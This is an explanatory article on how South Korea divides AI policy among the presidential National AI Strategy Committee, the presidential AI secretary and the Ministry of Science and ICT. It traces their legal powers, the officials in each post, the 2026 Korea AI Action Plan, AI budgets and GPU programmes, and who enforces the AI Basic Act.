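# Who runs AI policy in South Korea: the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential AI secretary and the science ministry

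## The three offices and where they came from

South Korea divides AI policy among three offices. The National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs, deliberates and decides on national policy. The senior presidential secretary for AI and future planning (the AI secretary) is an aide in the presidential office. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) runs most national AI programmes and administers the AI Basic Act, the country's general AI law. Its minister has also been a deputy prime minister since October 2025. President Lee Jae-myung's government, which took office in June 2025, set up this arrangement in its first four months by creating the AI secretary's post, rebuilding the committee from an older one and raising the science minister's rank.

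According to the ZDNet Korea report *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대* (장, 2026), the presidential office is meant to coordinate ministries, the committee to handle medium- and long-term strategy, and the science ministry to carry out policy. The report says the people in charge since the end of August 2026 are Lee Hae-min as AI secretary, Ha Jung-woo at the committee and Bae Kyung-hoon at the ministry.

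### Aide, committee and ministry

The legislation ministry's (법제처) handbook for officials, *2026년도 법제업무편람* (2026), reprints the Government Organization Act, which contains the basic rules of Korean government. Under Article 11, the president heads the government and directs the heads of all central agencies. He can suspend or cancel any of their orders he finds unlawful or unjust. The prime minister supervises the same agencies on the president's instructions. All three AI offices therefore ultimately answer to the president, but they differ in what they can do without him.

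Of the three offices, the presidential AI secretary can do the least alone. Article 14 sets up the presidential secretariat to assist the president and gives its staff no authority over ministries. A senior secretary can advise, call officials together and pass on what the president wants. Ministries have good reason to listen, but an aide's request binds them only to the extent that the president backs it.

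The AI secretary's post lacks legal power but is flexible. Article 8 requires a statute for political appointments in government agencies but exempts the presidential secretariat. A president can therefore reshape his staff by decree, without a vote in the National Assembly, and a later president could quickly drop the AI secretary the same way. Lee's predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, reshaped his staff in late 2023. Nam reported in *Yoon reinstates policy chief post to strengthen grip* that Yoon brought back the post of chief of staff for policy and replaced five senior secretaries after South Korea lost its bid for the 2030 World Expo.

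A presidential committee brings together ministers and outside experts. Article 4 lets agencies set up advisory bodies by presidential decree, while Article 5 requires a statute for a committee that carries out part of an agency's work independently. The first AI committee began with only a decree. Today's committee also has a basis in Articles 7 and 8 of the AI Basic Act, where its official English name is the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy. It has a small support team that includes civil servants on secondment. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee* (2025), the team took over its predecessor's work and budget. The committee's influence comes mostly from its members, who include the president and the ministers who must carry out the plans agreed there.

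Of the three offices, the science ministry has the fullest set of powers. It is one of nineteen ministries listed in Article 29 of the Government Organization Act, each headed by a minister who sits in the State Council, the Korean cabinet. Under Article 7, a minister controls the ministry's business and commands its staff. Ministers can also issue ministerial ordinances, which count as law alongside statutes and presidential decrees. Article 31 makes the science ministry responsible for AI policy, as well as areas such as research policy, nuclear research, telecommunications, radio spectrum and the post. The ministry is also responsible for the AI Basic Act, whose official English contents list includes articles on fact-finding investigations and administrative fines (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). Neither the presidential AI secretary nor the committee has comparable staff and programmes.

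### The committee of 2024

The direct predecessor of the National AI Strategy Committee was the National AI Committee. The science ministry launched an AI Strategy High-Level Council in April 2024, and on 30 July the cabinet approved rules that turned it into the National AI Committee, a presidential body. According to Asia Business Daily's *"Steering AI Policy Direction" Establishment of 'National AI Committee'*, the committee would have up to 45 members, including the president as chair and a vice chair whom he would choose from the private members. Its task was to "deliberate and coordinate" AI policy, including research and investment strategy, data centres, regulation, ethical principles and the effects of AI on education and work.

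Yoon opened the committee on 26 September 2024 at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, where the Go champion Lee Sedol had played the AI program AlphaGo eight years earlier. It had thirty private members and ten of ministerial level, according to the Office of the President's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024). Seven of the ten were ministers, from finance to culture, and the other three chaired the commissions for communications, personal information protection and the "digital platform government", a programme to put public services online. Yeom Jae-ho, president of Taejae University, became vice chair. The five subcommittees covered technology; industry and the public sector; talent and infrastructure; law; and safety.

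Two members came from the president's staff: the third deputy director of the National Security Office and the senior secretary for science and technology, Park Sang-wook, who served as the committee's secretary. There was no AI secretary yet in 2024. Park's role came closest, as he worked between the president, the committee and the ministry, but AI was only one part of his science brief. At the first meeting the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, outlined the direction of the national AI strategy, and Park briefed the press afterwards. Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office* reports that the committee's decisions included a national AI computing centre worth 2 trillion won, an AI safety institute by November and an AI Basic Act by the end of the year.

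The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024. The Act included a legal basis for the committee, as Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed* noted, but would not take effect until January 2026.

By then Yoon's presidency was collapsing. The Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025 over his declaration of martial law, and an early election followed in June. On 14 April Lee, then a candidate, announced a set of AI pledges headlined by 100 trillion won in investment. The pledges listed in Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheol-soo* begin with stronger functions for the presidential AI committee and include data clusters, AI colleges and a free Korean counterpart to ChatGPT. Ahn, a politician of the rival People Power Party, attacked the package the same day, though none of his reported objections concerned the committee. He compared the free chatbot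 to a public food-delivery app that had failed, and he faulted Lee for opposing an exemption for chip developers from the 52-hour working week.

The law firm Shin & Kim, in *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), describes the pledge as a promise that the president would lead AI governance in person. Yoon had already chaired the first committee, but in the firm's view that body had concentrated on advice, and its vice chair did not work full time. A September 2025 decree gave the renamed committee wider powers and a standing vice chair.

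### A new post in the presidential office

Lee started by reorganising his own staff. On 6 June 2025, days after he took office, his chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, announced a new office for "AI future planning". Asia Business Daily's *National Situation Room Expanded as Control Tower... New AI Secretary Established* gives the office's official remit as making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, developing growth strategies, and dealing with advanced technology, population and the climate crisis. The change still required amending the presidential office's rules.

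On 15 June Lee appointed Ha Jung-woo, head of the AI Innovation Center at Naver, the country's largest internet company, as a senior presidential secretary. The Korea Times (2025) reported that no previous presidential office had a senior secretary in charge of investment and policy for AI infrastructure. English-language outlets translate his title in several ways, and AI Matters' *South Korea Appoints Naver's Ha Jung-woo as First AI Policy Chief* gives it as "Chief of Future AI Strategy."

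Kang gave the official reasons. He introduced Ha as a pioneer of "sovereign AI", a country's capacity to build and run its own AI. He also said that Lee hoped Ha's experience at Naver would shape national policy, and that Lee argued the country would become competitive faster if someone who knew the field held both authority and responsibility.

The AI secretary is a senior secretary, which is equal in rank to a vice minister and one step below the science minister. The secretary reports to the chief of staff for policy, not directly to the president. Lee had given that job on 6 June to Kim Yong-beom, whose field is the economy. Kim is a former first vice minister of economy and finance and has also worked as an economist at the World Bank. Jang (2025), in *Top office appoints national policy director, newly established fiscal policy adviser*, calls Kim's post "director of national policy".

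The AI secretary's office has four main units, each under a secretary of lower rank:

- national AI policy
- science and technology research
- population policy
- climate, environment and energy

Only the first unit has AI in its name. One unit now handles science, which had its own senior secretary under Yoon. The other units cover the "future planning" half of the title, which groups long-term problems such as a low birth rate, an ageing population and climate change.

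정 (2026) argues that practice has drifted from this design in *AI미래기획수석은 'AI 수석'만이 아니다*, a column whose title means that the post is not only an "AI secretary". The columnist writes that people have come to see every unit in the office as existing for AI, and that the science ministry behaves like an "AI ministry". 정 fears that a government with a five-year term will favour results it can show within that term, at the expense of population policy, climate policy and basic research that needs a ten-year view. This is one journalist's reading, and the column does not measure how the office spends its time. 정 is right that the post formally covers more than AI, since the remit that Kang announced already included population and climate.

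### Ha, Bae and "sovereign AI"

Ha studied computer science at Seoul National University up to his doctorate and spent nine years as a research leader in Naver's AI division. He oversaw the company's large language model, HyperCLOVA X, which is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He had also led a team on large-scale public AI at the presidential committee for the digital platform government. He had argued for a dedicated government department for AI and digital innovation, according to Asia Business Daily's *"AI Twin Engines" Ha Jungwoo and Bae Kyunghoon*. Lee's government instead put Ha in the presidential office and left the programmes with the science ministry.

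Later in June, Lee nominated Bae Kyung-hoon as science minister. Bae had run LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory, where he was responsible for the language model Exaone. He has a doctorate in electronic engineering from Kwangwoon University. He too had advised the state, as a member of the 2024 committee. Kang presented the two appointments as a pair and said he expected Bae and Ha to strengthen the country's AI technology together.

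Both men wanted South Korea to have AI models of its own. 비즈한국's *Naver Cloud Center Head Ha Jung-woo Appointed as Senior Presidential Secretary* describes such "sovereign AI" as reflecting a country's language, culture, institutions and values. One argument for it is that foreign models get Korean matters wrong, for instance by labelling the East Sea the "Sea of Japan". Ha put more weight on catching up quickly and turning known methods into working services than on Korea inventing every technology itself.

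He proposed that the government obtain AI accelerators, the specialised chips on which companies train models, and supply them to domestic firms. In return, those firms would release Korean language models as open source, free for others to build on. He answered the worry that a few companies would capture the chips by arguing that public ownership could guarantee fair distribution. He also wanted South Korea to lead a coalition of middle-sized powers concerned about technological dependence.

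Bae argued that Korean developers could beat the Chinese company DeepSeek on both quality and price, and that giving up on a national foundation model, a general model that others build on, would mean abandoning a strategic asset. He conceded that Korea could hardly match the largest foreign companies financially, so he favoured specialised AI for fields such as biology and manufacturing.

The president agreed with both men, so the top of the new structure held one view on the central question of AI policy. That made quick decisions more likely but left fewer people inside to challenge the premise. Asia Business Daily reported early worries about whether two men from company laboratories could run large organisations and whether sovereign AI would crowd out other work. Both men had also come from firms that were building the kind of model the policy favoured.

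### June 2025 to January 2026

- 6 June 2025: Kang announced the office for AI and future planning, and Kim Yong-beom became chief of staff for policy.
- 15 June 2025: Lee appointed Ha as the first AI secretary.
- Late June 2025: Lee nominated Bae as science minister. Bae was in office by 4 September, when he chaired a meeting on AI in science, as Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* shows.
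- 4 September 2025: A presidential decree replaced the 2024 committee with the National AI Strategy Committee.
- 8 September 2025: The new committee held its first plenary meeting, with 34 private experts and Lim Moon-yeong, head of a company called Future Transition, as standing vice chair, according to Asia Business Daily's *Presidential National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee Launched*.
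- 1 October 2025: An amended Government Organization Act made the science minister a deputy prime minister.
- November 2025: The committee finished a draft of the Korea AI Action Plan, the government-wide AI plan. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the final text, records that the draft had gone through a council of the ministries' chief AI officers, with the AI secretary in the chair.
- 22 January 2026: The AI Basic Act took effect and gave the committee its basis in statute.

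## Setting the strategy: what the committee decides

Presidential Decree No. 35735 of September 2025 and the AI Basic Act both give the committee the power to decide on national AI policy, but other institutions must carry out most of its decisions.

### The decree of September 2025

The cabinet approved the decree on 2 September, and the prime minister and the science minister countersigned it. According to Digital Policy Alert, the decree repealed the 2024 committee's rules and ended its members' terms but left its earlier decisions valid. Lee could therefore choose new members without reopening those decisions.

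Shin & Kim list three functions that the decree added to those of the 2024 committee:

- setting a national vision and a medium- and long-term strategy for AI
- coordinating AI policies and projects between ministries
- checking how ministries carry out those policies and projects, and managing the results

The decree also raised the maximum membership from 45 to 50, increased the number of vice chairs from one to three, and made the civilian vice chair's job full-time. The ministers of defence, health and welfare, environment, labour, and small businesses gained seats. Private experts still hold more seats than ministers and minister-level officials, who hold 13 according to MLex's *South Korea approves creation of reorganized, strengthened AI committee* (2025).

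MLex's *South Korea enacts regulation on reorganized national AI strategy committee* (2025) describes the change as a move from an industry-centred model to a strategy that also covers security and oversight across sectors. The choice of new ministers fits that description, since in defence, welfare and labour the government has to deal with the effects of AI as well as promote it.

The committee's fifty members rarely meet in full, so smaller groups do most of the detailed planning. The steering committee, a working board that meets between plenary sessions, first met on 11 September 2025 and discussed the coming Action Plan and how to manage the following year's AI budget. The committee also formed eight subcommittees of about ten people each. Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Ramps Up Activities* reports that 33 private members of the committee and 52 additional experts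 joined them.

By mid-2026 the committee had ten subcommittees, two special committees and a task force. The subcommittees cover technology and infrastructure, science, industry, public services, data, society, defence and security, global cooperation, education and talent, and "AI democracy".

### The committee in the AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act as first passed used the 2024 committee's name, so Lee's government needed to amend it before it took effect. On 30 December 2025, the National Assembly approved an amendment that merged nine bills (MLex, 2025). According to Digital Today, a South Korean technology news outlet, the amendment renamed the committee, strengthened its power to deliberate and decide, and gave it a legal basis as the "control tower" of national AI policy. That part of the amendment took effect with the Act in January 2026.

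The Ministry of Science and ICT's official English contents list shows five relevant articles. Article 6 covers the AI master plan, Article 7 the committee and Article 8 its functions. Article 9 deals with members who must stay out of a decision, a useful rule for a committee that includes people from companies. Article 10 provides for standing committees of experts.

The Act leaves details of the committee's composition and operation to its enforcement decree, according to Shin & Kim (2026). A later government could therefore change those details without a vote in the National Assembly, but it would need one to remove the committee from the law.

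The AI secretary also sits on the committee. The secretary chairs the council of the ministries' chief AI officers, and under the 2025 decree the president picks that chair from among the committee's members.

An agenda paper from the committee's predecessor, dated February 2025, most clearly shows what the committee's power to "decide" amounts to. Yoo Sang-im, then the science minister, submitted his ministry's plan to expand computing infrastructure for AI. The predecessor's formal decision was a single sentence adopting the plan as attached.

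A decision of this kind settles the government's position, and ministries then use their own powers, staff and money to act on it. It carries weight largely because the president chairs the committee, so a minister who ignored it would be ignoring a decision his own superior had presided over. That pressure depends on the president's interest, and is likely to be much weaker for a minor recommendation than for a project he follows himself.

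### How the Action Plan came about

The Korea AI Action Plan is the committee's main decision so far. The committee set the plan's direction at its own launch on 8 September 2025, with three aims: building an ecosystem for AI innovation, spreading AI throughout the country, and contributing to a "global AI basic society". Under these aims it defined twelve strategic areas, from computing and data to defence and culture.

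Over the next three months the subcommittees and six task forces held about 100 meetings, including a debate that ran overnight, to produce the November draft. The committee presented the draft to the press on 15 December and to 330 institutions and associations on 30 December. It received 559 public comments, according to Digital Today, and negotiated with ministries before confirming the final plan on 25 February 2026.

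The ministry wrote the 2025 agenda paper and the committee approved it. For the Action Plan, the committee's own experts wrote the draft instead, and the ministries responded to it. The ministries still had two chances to change the text, first through their chief AI officers and again in the final negotiations.

The plan contains 99 tasks. Each one briefly describes a problem and then gives one or more "policy recommendations", 326 in all. A typical recommendation names a ministry, the partners it should work with, what it should produce and by which quarter. The Korean wording is firmer than "recommendation" suggests, because a ministry "establishes" or "submits" something by a date, and some recommendations add that the other ministries concerned will follow.

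The first task shows how this can change policy. The government already intended to obtain at least 50,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that companies use to train AI models, by 2030. The Action Plan gives the science ministry until the end of 2028 to obtain them and sets a March 2026 deadline for a plan to use them.

### Who has to do what

The plan's own summary counts the recommendations by the body in charge:

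| Lead body | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Science ministry | 121 |
| Education ministry | 32 |
| Industry ministry | 31 |
| Interior ministry | 25 |
| Defence ministry | 23 |
| Health and welfare ministry | 17 |
| Ministry for small businesses | 12 |
| Land ministry | 11 |
| National Intelligence Service | 10 |
| The committee itself | 9 |
| Others | 35 |

The science ministry leads more than a third of the recommendations, nearly four times as many as the education ministry, which comes next. The committee leads fewer than 3 per cent. These figures count every recommendation equally, whether it is a plan for a voucher scheme or the purchase of 50,000 chips, but they still show how much the committee relies on one ministry to turn its strategy into programmes.

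Of the 326 recommendations, 81 were due in the first quarter of 2026, 185 later that year and 60 from 2027 onwards. Because the committee confirmed the plan on 25 February, ministries had less than five weeks for the first group. They had known what was in the draft since November, and some of the work was probably well advanced. The strategy for "K-Moonshot", a programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research, was due by the end of March and was ready in February.

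The committee and the science ministry issued the Action Plan jointly because it is both the committee's strategy and the master plan that Article 6 of the AI Basic Act requires from the science minister. As Shin & Kim explained when the Act passed, the minister must draw up this plan every three years with the other ministries concerned. The Action Plan's second title identifies it as the master plan for 2026 to 2028.

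Both sides gain from this. The committee's recommendations become part of a plan that the law requires, and the science ministry can point to the president's committee when it asks other ministries for help. But responsibility becomes harder to trace. The Action Plan assigns the K-Moonshot strategy to the science ministry and a plan for the humanoid robot industry to the industry ministry. Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished* (2026), an account of the committee's report on its first year, presents both as the work of the committee's subcommittees. The experts and the ministries may well have written them together, but the two sources differ on who is responsible.

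### One recommendation: who governs data

Task 8 of the plan, on AI and data governance, shows how the committee and the ministries are meant to take turns. It addresses fragmentation. Three laws cover public data, the use of data in administration and the data industry. Four bodies supervise policy or settle disputes, and public institutions appoint one officer for providing public data and another for using data in their own work. The plan attributes this to the lack of a single national system under a chief data officer. It also notes that the country has no national chief technology officer.

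Some of this had begun to change before the plan was final. The government turned the statistics office into a national data agency in September 2025, and on 10 February 2026 it named the agency's head as national chief data officer. The Action Plan sets out the remaining work in three steps:

1. By the end of June 2026, the committee draws up an overall plan. It is to create a system for a chief technology officer, reorganise the one for the chief data officer, and divide the work between these two and the chief AI officer.
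2. By the end of September, the science ministry, in its role as deputy prime minister's office, leads the interior ministry, the industry ministry, the data agency and others in writing an implementation plan.
3. By the end of December, the same ministries submit a government bill to the National Assembly.

Until the law changes, the science ministry is to run the chief technology officer system under a new presidential decree.

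Each step depends on the one before, so a delay at the committee holds up everyone else. There is no public sign that it finished the first step on time. The overall plan is missing from Digital Today's list of the committee's results in mid-2026 and from Money Today's account of the September report. Money Today lists the data subcommittee's achievements as guidelines for making public data easier for AI to read, for example by converting files in HWP, a Korean word-processing format that AI systems struggle with. This is weak evidence, since a news article can leave things out. But the committee was presenting its successes in September, and it would probably have included a finished plan for all of data governance.

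The standing vice chair, Lim Moon-yeong, had also left by then to run for the National Assembly, which probably hurt a plan that required several ministries to give up powers.

A similar recommendation on computer security progressed faster. The committee had until the end of March 2026 to write a roadmap for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a system in which outside researchers can legally report security flaws so that organisations can fix them before the details become public. It announced the roadmap on 25 February, the day it confirmed the Action Plan. The science ministry and the National Intelligence Service are to write guidelines by the end of 2026 and pursue changes to the law in 2027.

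Both cases follow the same sequence of roadmap, ministry plan and legislation. The security roadmap introduces a practice that the United States and the European Union already use, whereas the data plan requires redrawing the boundaries between existing offices. The committee seems better placed to introduce a practice already used abroad than to redraw those boundaries, though two cases are too few to be sure.

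### Following up, and the money

The decree makes the committee responsible for checking on implementation, which it can do against the plan's quarterly deadlines. The subcommittees and task forces follow progress on their own tasks, and the chief AI officer council monitors and evaluates the ministries. However, the published results are mostly strategies and plans. Neither Digital Today nor Money Today reports how many of the 81 recommendations due in the first quarter ministries completed, which would be the simplest test of whether the checking works.

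The committee also advises on AI spending. In September 2025 the government proposed 10.1 trillion won for AI in the following year's budget, and the committee said it would review the planned projects with the ministries before the ministries announced them. On 4 March 2026 it published a combined AI budget of 9.9 trillion won, spread over 741 projects in 41 ministries and agencies. Having the figures in one place lets the committee and outsiders look for projects that duplicate each other. The small difference between the two totals does not show whether the committee's advice changed any of the projects.

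The committee does not control the money. It can ask for changes to budget rules, but the budget ministry writes them. For example, one recommendation in the Action Plan would require data from government projects to go into shared platforms. To make this work before the law changes, the plan asks the budget ministry to revise its guidelines for preparing budgets, in consultation with the science ministry.

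### Is it more than an advisory body?

Money Today's *One Year Since Inauguration of National AI Strategy Committee* says the committee was set up to oversee and coordinate AI strategy across ministries "rather than serving merely as an advisory body". In 2025, Shin & Kim expected it to have this role.

The claim holds for strategy. The committee wrote the national plan, set deadlines for ministries and had the plan adopted as the master plan that the law requires. At least one of its ideas has also become law. The Action Plan called for incentives to build data centres outside the Seoul region, and according to Money Today, the committee had such incentives included in a special law on AI data centres that takes effect in March 2027.

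The committee's authority is weaker when a decision needs a ministry's cooperation. In April 2026 it reached an agreement with the interior and culture ministries to restrict HWP attachments in government systems, including the civil service's email. If restricting a file format takes negotiation with two ministries, larger changes will too.

The committee has the most influence when the president uses it directly. On 26 September 2025 a fire broke out at a government data centre in Daejeon after a lithium-ion battery sparked while workers were moving it. All 709 government systems at the centre stopped, and full recovery took 95 days. According to the committee's own paper on the fire, Lee instructed it on 28 September to completely redesign how the state manages its information systems and report back to him. Two days later, the committee had a task force working on it.

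The committee presented its proposals on 25 February 2026, together with the Action Plan. The government is to build backup systems for 134 of its services during 2026 and to test private cloud backup for three essential ones, including its budget and postal systems. The ministries are responsible for government information systems, but Lee chose to give the redesign to the committee. Nothing in the decree or the Act would have let the committee take it on with the same authority on its own initiative.

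## Coordinating ministries, running programmes and enforcing the law

After the committee adopts a plan, the science ministry handles much of the work of getting ministries to cooperate, spending the money and applying the law. Its minister, Bae, also coordinates other ministers as a deputy prime minister.

### The return of a science deputy prime minister

President Roh Moo-hyun's government first gave the science minister the rank of deputy prime minister in 2004, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister for Science and Technology Reinstated After 17 Years* (2025). Lee Myung-bak's government merged the ministry with the education ministry in 2008 and abolished the post. Asia Business Daily reported that Lee Jae-myung's rival in the 2025 presidential election, Kim Moon-soo of the People Power Party, had also promised to restore it.

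The interior ministry announced the reorganisation plan on 7 September 2025. The National Assembly passed it on 26 September by 174 votes to 1, with 5 abstentions, after the People Power Party forced a 24-hour filibuster and then did not take part in the vote. The bill's centrepiece was the abolition of the Prosecutors' Office, as Asia Business Daily's *Government Organization Act Amendment Passed in National Assembly Led by Ruling Party* shows, so the vote is weak evidence of what lawmakers thought of the science post. The new rank took effect on 1 October.

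The government abolished the post of deputy prime minister for social affairs at the same time, leaving two deputy prime ministers, one for the economy and one for science.

Bae can call ministers together, set their agenda and press them for results, but he does not command their staff. MLex's *South Korea's science ministry upgraded to lead government AI policy* (2025) describes the new power as authority to "direct" other government bodies on AI policy, which is probably too strong. Asia Business Daily (2025), reporting on the first day of the new system, describes the role as overseeing and coordinating national policy on science, technology and AI.

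The rank also brings access to the prime minister, who on 2 October held the first in a series of small meetings with both deputy prime ministers as core members.

The science minister's rank of deputy prime minister does not bring control of the budget. The amendment that conferred the rank also moved budgeting from the economy and finance ministry to an Office for Planning and Budget under the prime minister from 2 January 2026, so neither deputy prime minister's ministry now writes the national budget. Asia Business Daily expected the science ministry to gain more say over research spending, which the government had set at 35.3 trillion won for 2026. But major research plans also pass through the presidential advisory council on science and technology. *AI 3대 강국 도약 목표…5년간 R&D 200조 투자* (이, 2026) reported that the council approved a master plan in June 2026 for more than 200 trillion won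 of research spending over five years.

### The AI Policy Office

The ministry reorganised itself to match the new rank. According to Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister System for Science, Technology, and Artificial Intelligence Officially Launched*, it expanded its AI bureau into an AI Policy Office with two divisions, each under a director general:

- AI policy planning designs national policy and the legal framework, supports the industry, works on safety and trust, and develops talent.
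- AI infrastructure policy covers computing, data and cloud services, and helps the public sector, industry and the regions adopt AI.

A separate director general for science, technology and AI policy cooperation works directly under Bae. The director general's unit supports Bae's dealings with other ministries, while the AI Policy Office handles the ministry's own AI work.

The ministry also set up six task forces with about 40 outside experts on 30 September 2025, according to Shin & Kim's *과기정통부, 「AI 핵심 프로젝트 TF」 발대식 개최* (2025). They cover AI services for the public, scientific research, AI in government, support for industry and start-ups, talent, and infrastructure. The committee has subcommittees on most of the same subjects, but these mostly write recommendations for ministries, while the task forces plan projects that the science ministry will run itself.

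### Two channels to the ministries

Two bodies bring ministries together on AI between the committee's meetings. The AI secretary runs one and the deputy prime minister runs the other.

| | Chief AI officer council | Science and AI ministers' meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | AI secretary | Deputy prime minister |
| Members | Each ministry's chief AI officer, usually a vice minister | Ministers and heads of other central agencies |
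| Basis | AI Basic Act and the committee's decree | The deputy prime minister's coordinating role |
| Subject | AI | Science, technology and AI |
| Meetings held | 5 by 2 October 2026 | 13 by 30 September 2026 |

The chief AI officer council discussed the draft Action Plan and the work of the task force that the AI secretary co-led on the Daejeon data centre fire. The council had met four times by the end of May 2026, according to Digital Today's *National AI Strategy Committee releases 8 months of results*. *정부, AI 협력체계 재가동…이해민 AI수석 "부처 간 쟁점 챙길 것"* (김, 2026) reported that the fifth meeting, on 2 October, was the council's first in about nine months. For part of that time, there was no AI secretary to chair it.

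Lee Hae-min chaired the October meeting as the new AI secretary and opened the council to agencies headed by vice ministers. 박 (2026), in *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재*, quotes Lee complaining that walls between ministries slow good policies. Lee promised to follow up on problems instead of only hearing each ministry's report.

Roh's government created the ministers' meeting, Lee Myung-bak's abolished it, and Moon Jae-in's revived it in 2018. After the end of 2021, it did not meet again until Bae's ministry brought it back on 24 November 2025. Asia Business Daily's *First Science and Technology Ministerial Meeting under Lee Administration* reports that the heads of 14 central agencies attended. Bae is the official chair, but Prime Minister Kim Min-seok presided over that first session. The government planned monthly meetings and has held them slightly more often.

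The first session discussed ten AI services for daily life, including a tax adviser for small taxpayers and a tool for comparing food prices. The services come from different ministries and share 13 billion won over two years. In April 2026 the ministers discussed the interior ministry's plan to extend OnAI, an AI work platform for civil servants, from four agencies to 47, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Paik Kang-hoon Presides Over the 8th Science and Technology* (2026).

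The meetings also cover subjects other than AI. The April meeting approved a plan to use technology against drug smuggling. The September meeting discussed seven "SEED" projects in fields such as quantum technology and small nuclear reactors, with 4 trillion won for 2027 (송, 2026, *정부, 7대 SEED 프로젝트 계획 확정…내년 4조 투자*).

The two channels overlap most on how ministries adopt AI in their own work. The Action Plan assigns this to the chief AI officers, but on 29 May 2026 Bae took it to the ministers' meeting, where officials reviewed progress, technology and data in ten fields, including manufacturing, health care and farming. Asia Business Daily's *Paik Kyunghun* (2026) adds that the science ministry's support programmes are meant to speed up other ministries' projects. The chief AI officers had not met for months, so the ministers' meeting was the only one of the two channels still active.

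In a disagreement between the two channels, the ministers would have the advantage, because a chief AI officer is normally a vice minister and cannot commit a ministry against its minister's wishes. The AI secretary, however, has the backing of the presidential office. If that did not settle the dispute, it could go to the committee, which has its own power to coordinate ministries and where the president has the final say.

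It makes most sense for vice ministers to work out the details and for ministers to settle what remains. That requires the AI secretary and the deputy prime minister to agree on which issues go to each group, and the law does little to force them to agree.

### GPUs, a computing centre and Korean models

The science ministry has the most freedom in its own programmes. It can choose which companies receive chips and what they must do in return without another ministry's agreement. It still needs funding, especially for the largest projects.

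A government plan from April 2025, before Lee took office, set aside 1.46 trillion won for 10,000 advanced GPUs by the end of that year, or about 146 million won per chip, according to *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (2025). At the same price, the Action Plan's target of 50,000 chips by the end of 2028 would cost 7.3 trillion won, nearly three quarters of the whole government's AI budget for 2026. That sum is large enough that the ministry cannot reach the target without the budget office, although prices will change and the spending covers several years.

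In February 2026 Lee Jin-soo, a director general at the science ministry, listed securing 37,000 GPUs among the main strategies in the year's work plan, according to Digital Today's *KTOA holds 8th AI Future Value Forum looks at government policy roadmap* (2026). The ministry must also decide by the end of 2026 how to share out the government's chips.

The defence ministry is also planning a large computing facility, as the defence strategy that ministers discussed in November 2025 includes a military AI data centre with 10,000 to 50,000 GPUs.

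The April 2025 plan called for a special-purpose company to build the national AI computing centre, which was to open by 2027. Up to half of the centre's AI chips are to be Korean by 2030. Construction had begun by early August 2026, according to *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다* (박, 2026).

The homegrown foundation model project is the main product of the "sovereign AI" policy that Bae and Ha both supported. In July 2026 Bae proposed a second track, a "frontier" model that would compete with the world's best. He cited Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, as evidence that a company could do this at relatively low cost. But he had not settled the funding or the method. *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 확보 못하면 글로벌 기업에 종속...피지컬AI 3년 내 성과* (서, 2026) quotes him as saying that the ministry was still drawing up a plan and persuading others within the government. Although he is a deputy prime minister,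 he needs their support before a project of this size can start. In September he was still describing the frontier project as something to prepare.

In July 2026 the ministry set out AI for Everyone, a programme that revives Lee's campaign promise of a free Korean chatbot. Selected companies get access to government GPUs. They can charge for premium features but must keep essential functions free, even after they have used up that computing time. They must use Korean models unless none can do a particular job well enough. The ministry planned a general chatbot and agents for public services in 2026, followed by personal assistants from 2027, according to *AI access is now basic right, presidential aide says* (Bahk, 2026).

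The launch shows the presidential office and the ministry in their usual roles. Kim Yong-beom, the chief of staff for policy, argued publicly that access to AI should be a basic right. On the same day, the ministry explained the conditions for companies.

K-Moonshot is the science ministry's programme to double the productivity of Korean research by 2030 and complete twelve national missions by 2035, including the development of ten blockbuster drugs with AI. 과학기술정보통신부's *AI시대 과학기술 경쟁력 대도약을 위한 K-문샷 추진전략(안)* (2026) measures productivity by South Korea's share of the most-cited 1 per cent of papers, which the ministry wants to raise from 4.1 to 8.2 per cent. This measure is imperfect because researchers can win more citations without producing more useful results for the money.

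### Who enforces the AI Basic Act

The science ministry is also the main enforcer of the AI Basic Act. The contents list from the Ministry of Science and ICT shows what it has to enforce:

- transparency about the use of AI (Article 31)
- safety (Article 32)
- extra responsibilities for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights (Article 34)
- impact assessments for such systems (Article 35)
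- the appointment of a representative in South Korea (Article 36)

Article 33 provides for confirming whether a system counts as high-impact, a status that brings extra responsibilities. Article 40 covers investigations, and Article 43 covers administrative fines.

Seventeen of the Act's articles deal with developing technology and the industry. Ten others, including those on companies' duties, deal with ethics and trust. The OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the certification of safety and trustworthiness as voluntary.

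The ministry also drafts the enforcement decree, which gives it considerable influence over how the law works in practice. The changes it proposed in May 2026, to take effect on 21 July, were mostly about promoting AI. They would extend help with AI services to job seekers and farmers, and have an industry association check which products count as AI. These checks matter commercially because the Act requires public bodies to prioritise AI products when buying. Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared* notes that officials are not liable for losses from such purchases unless they acted with intent or gross negligence.

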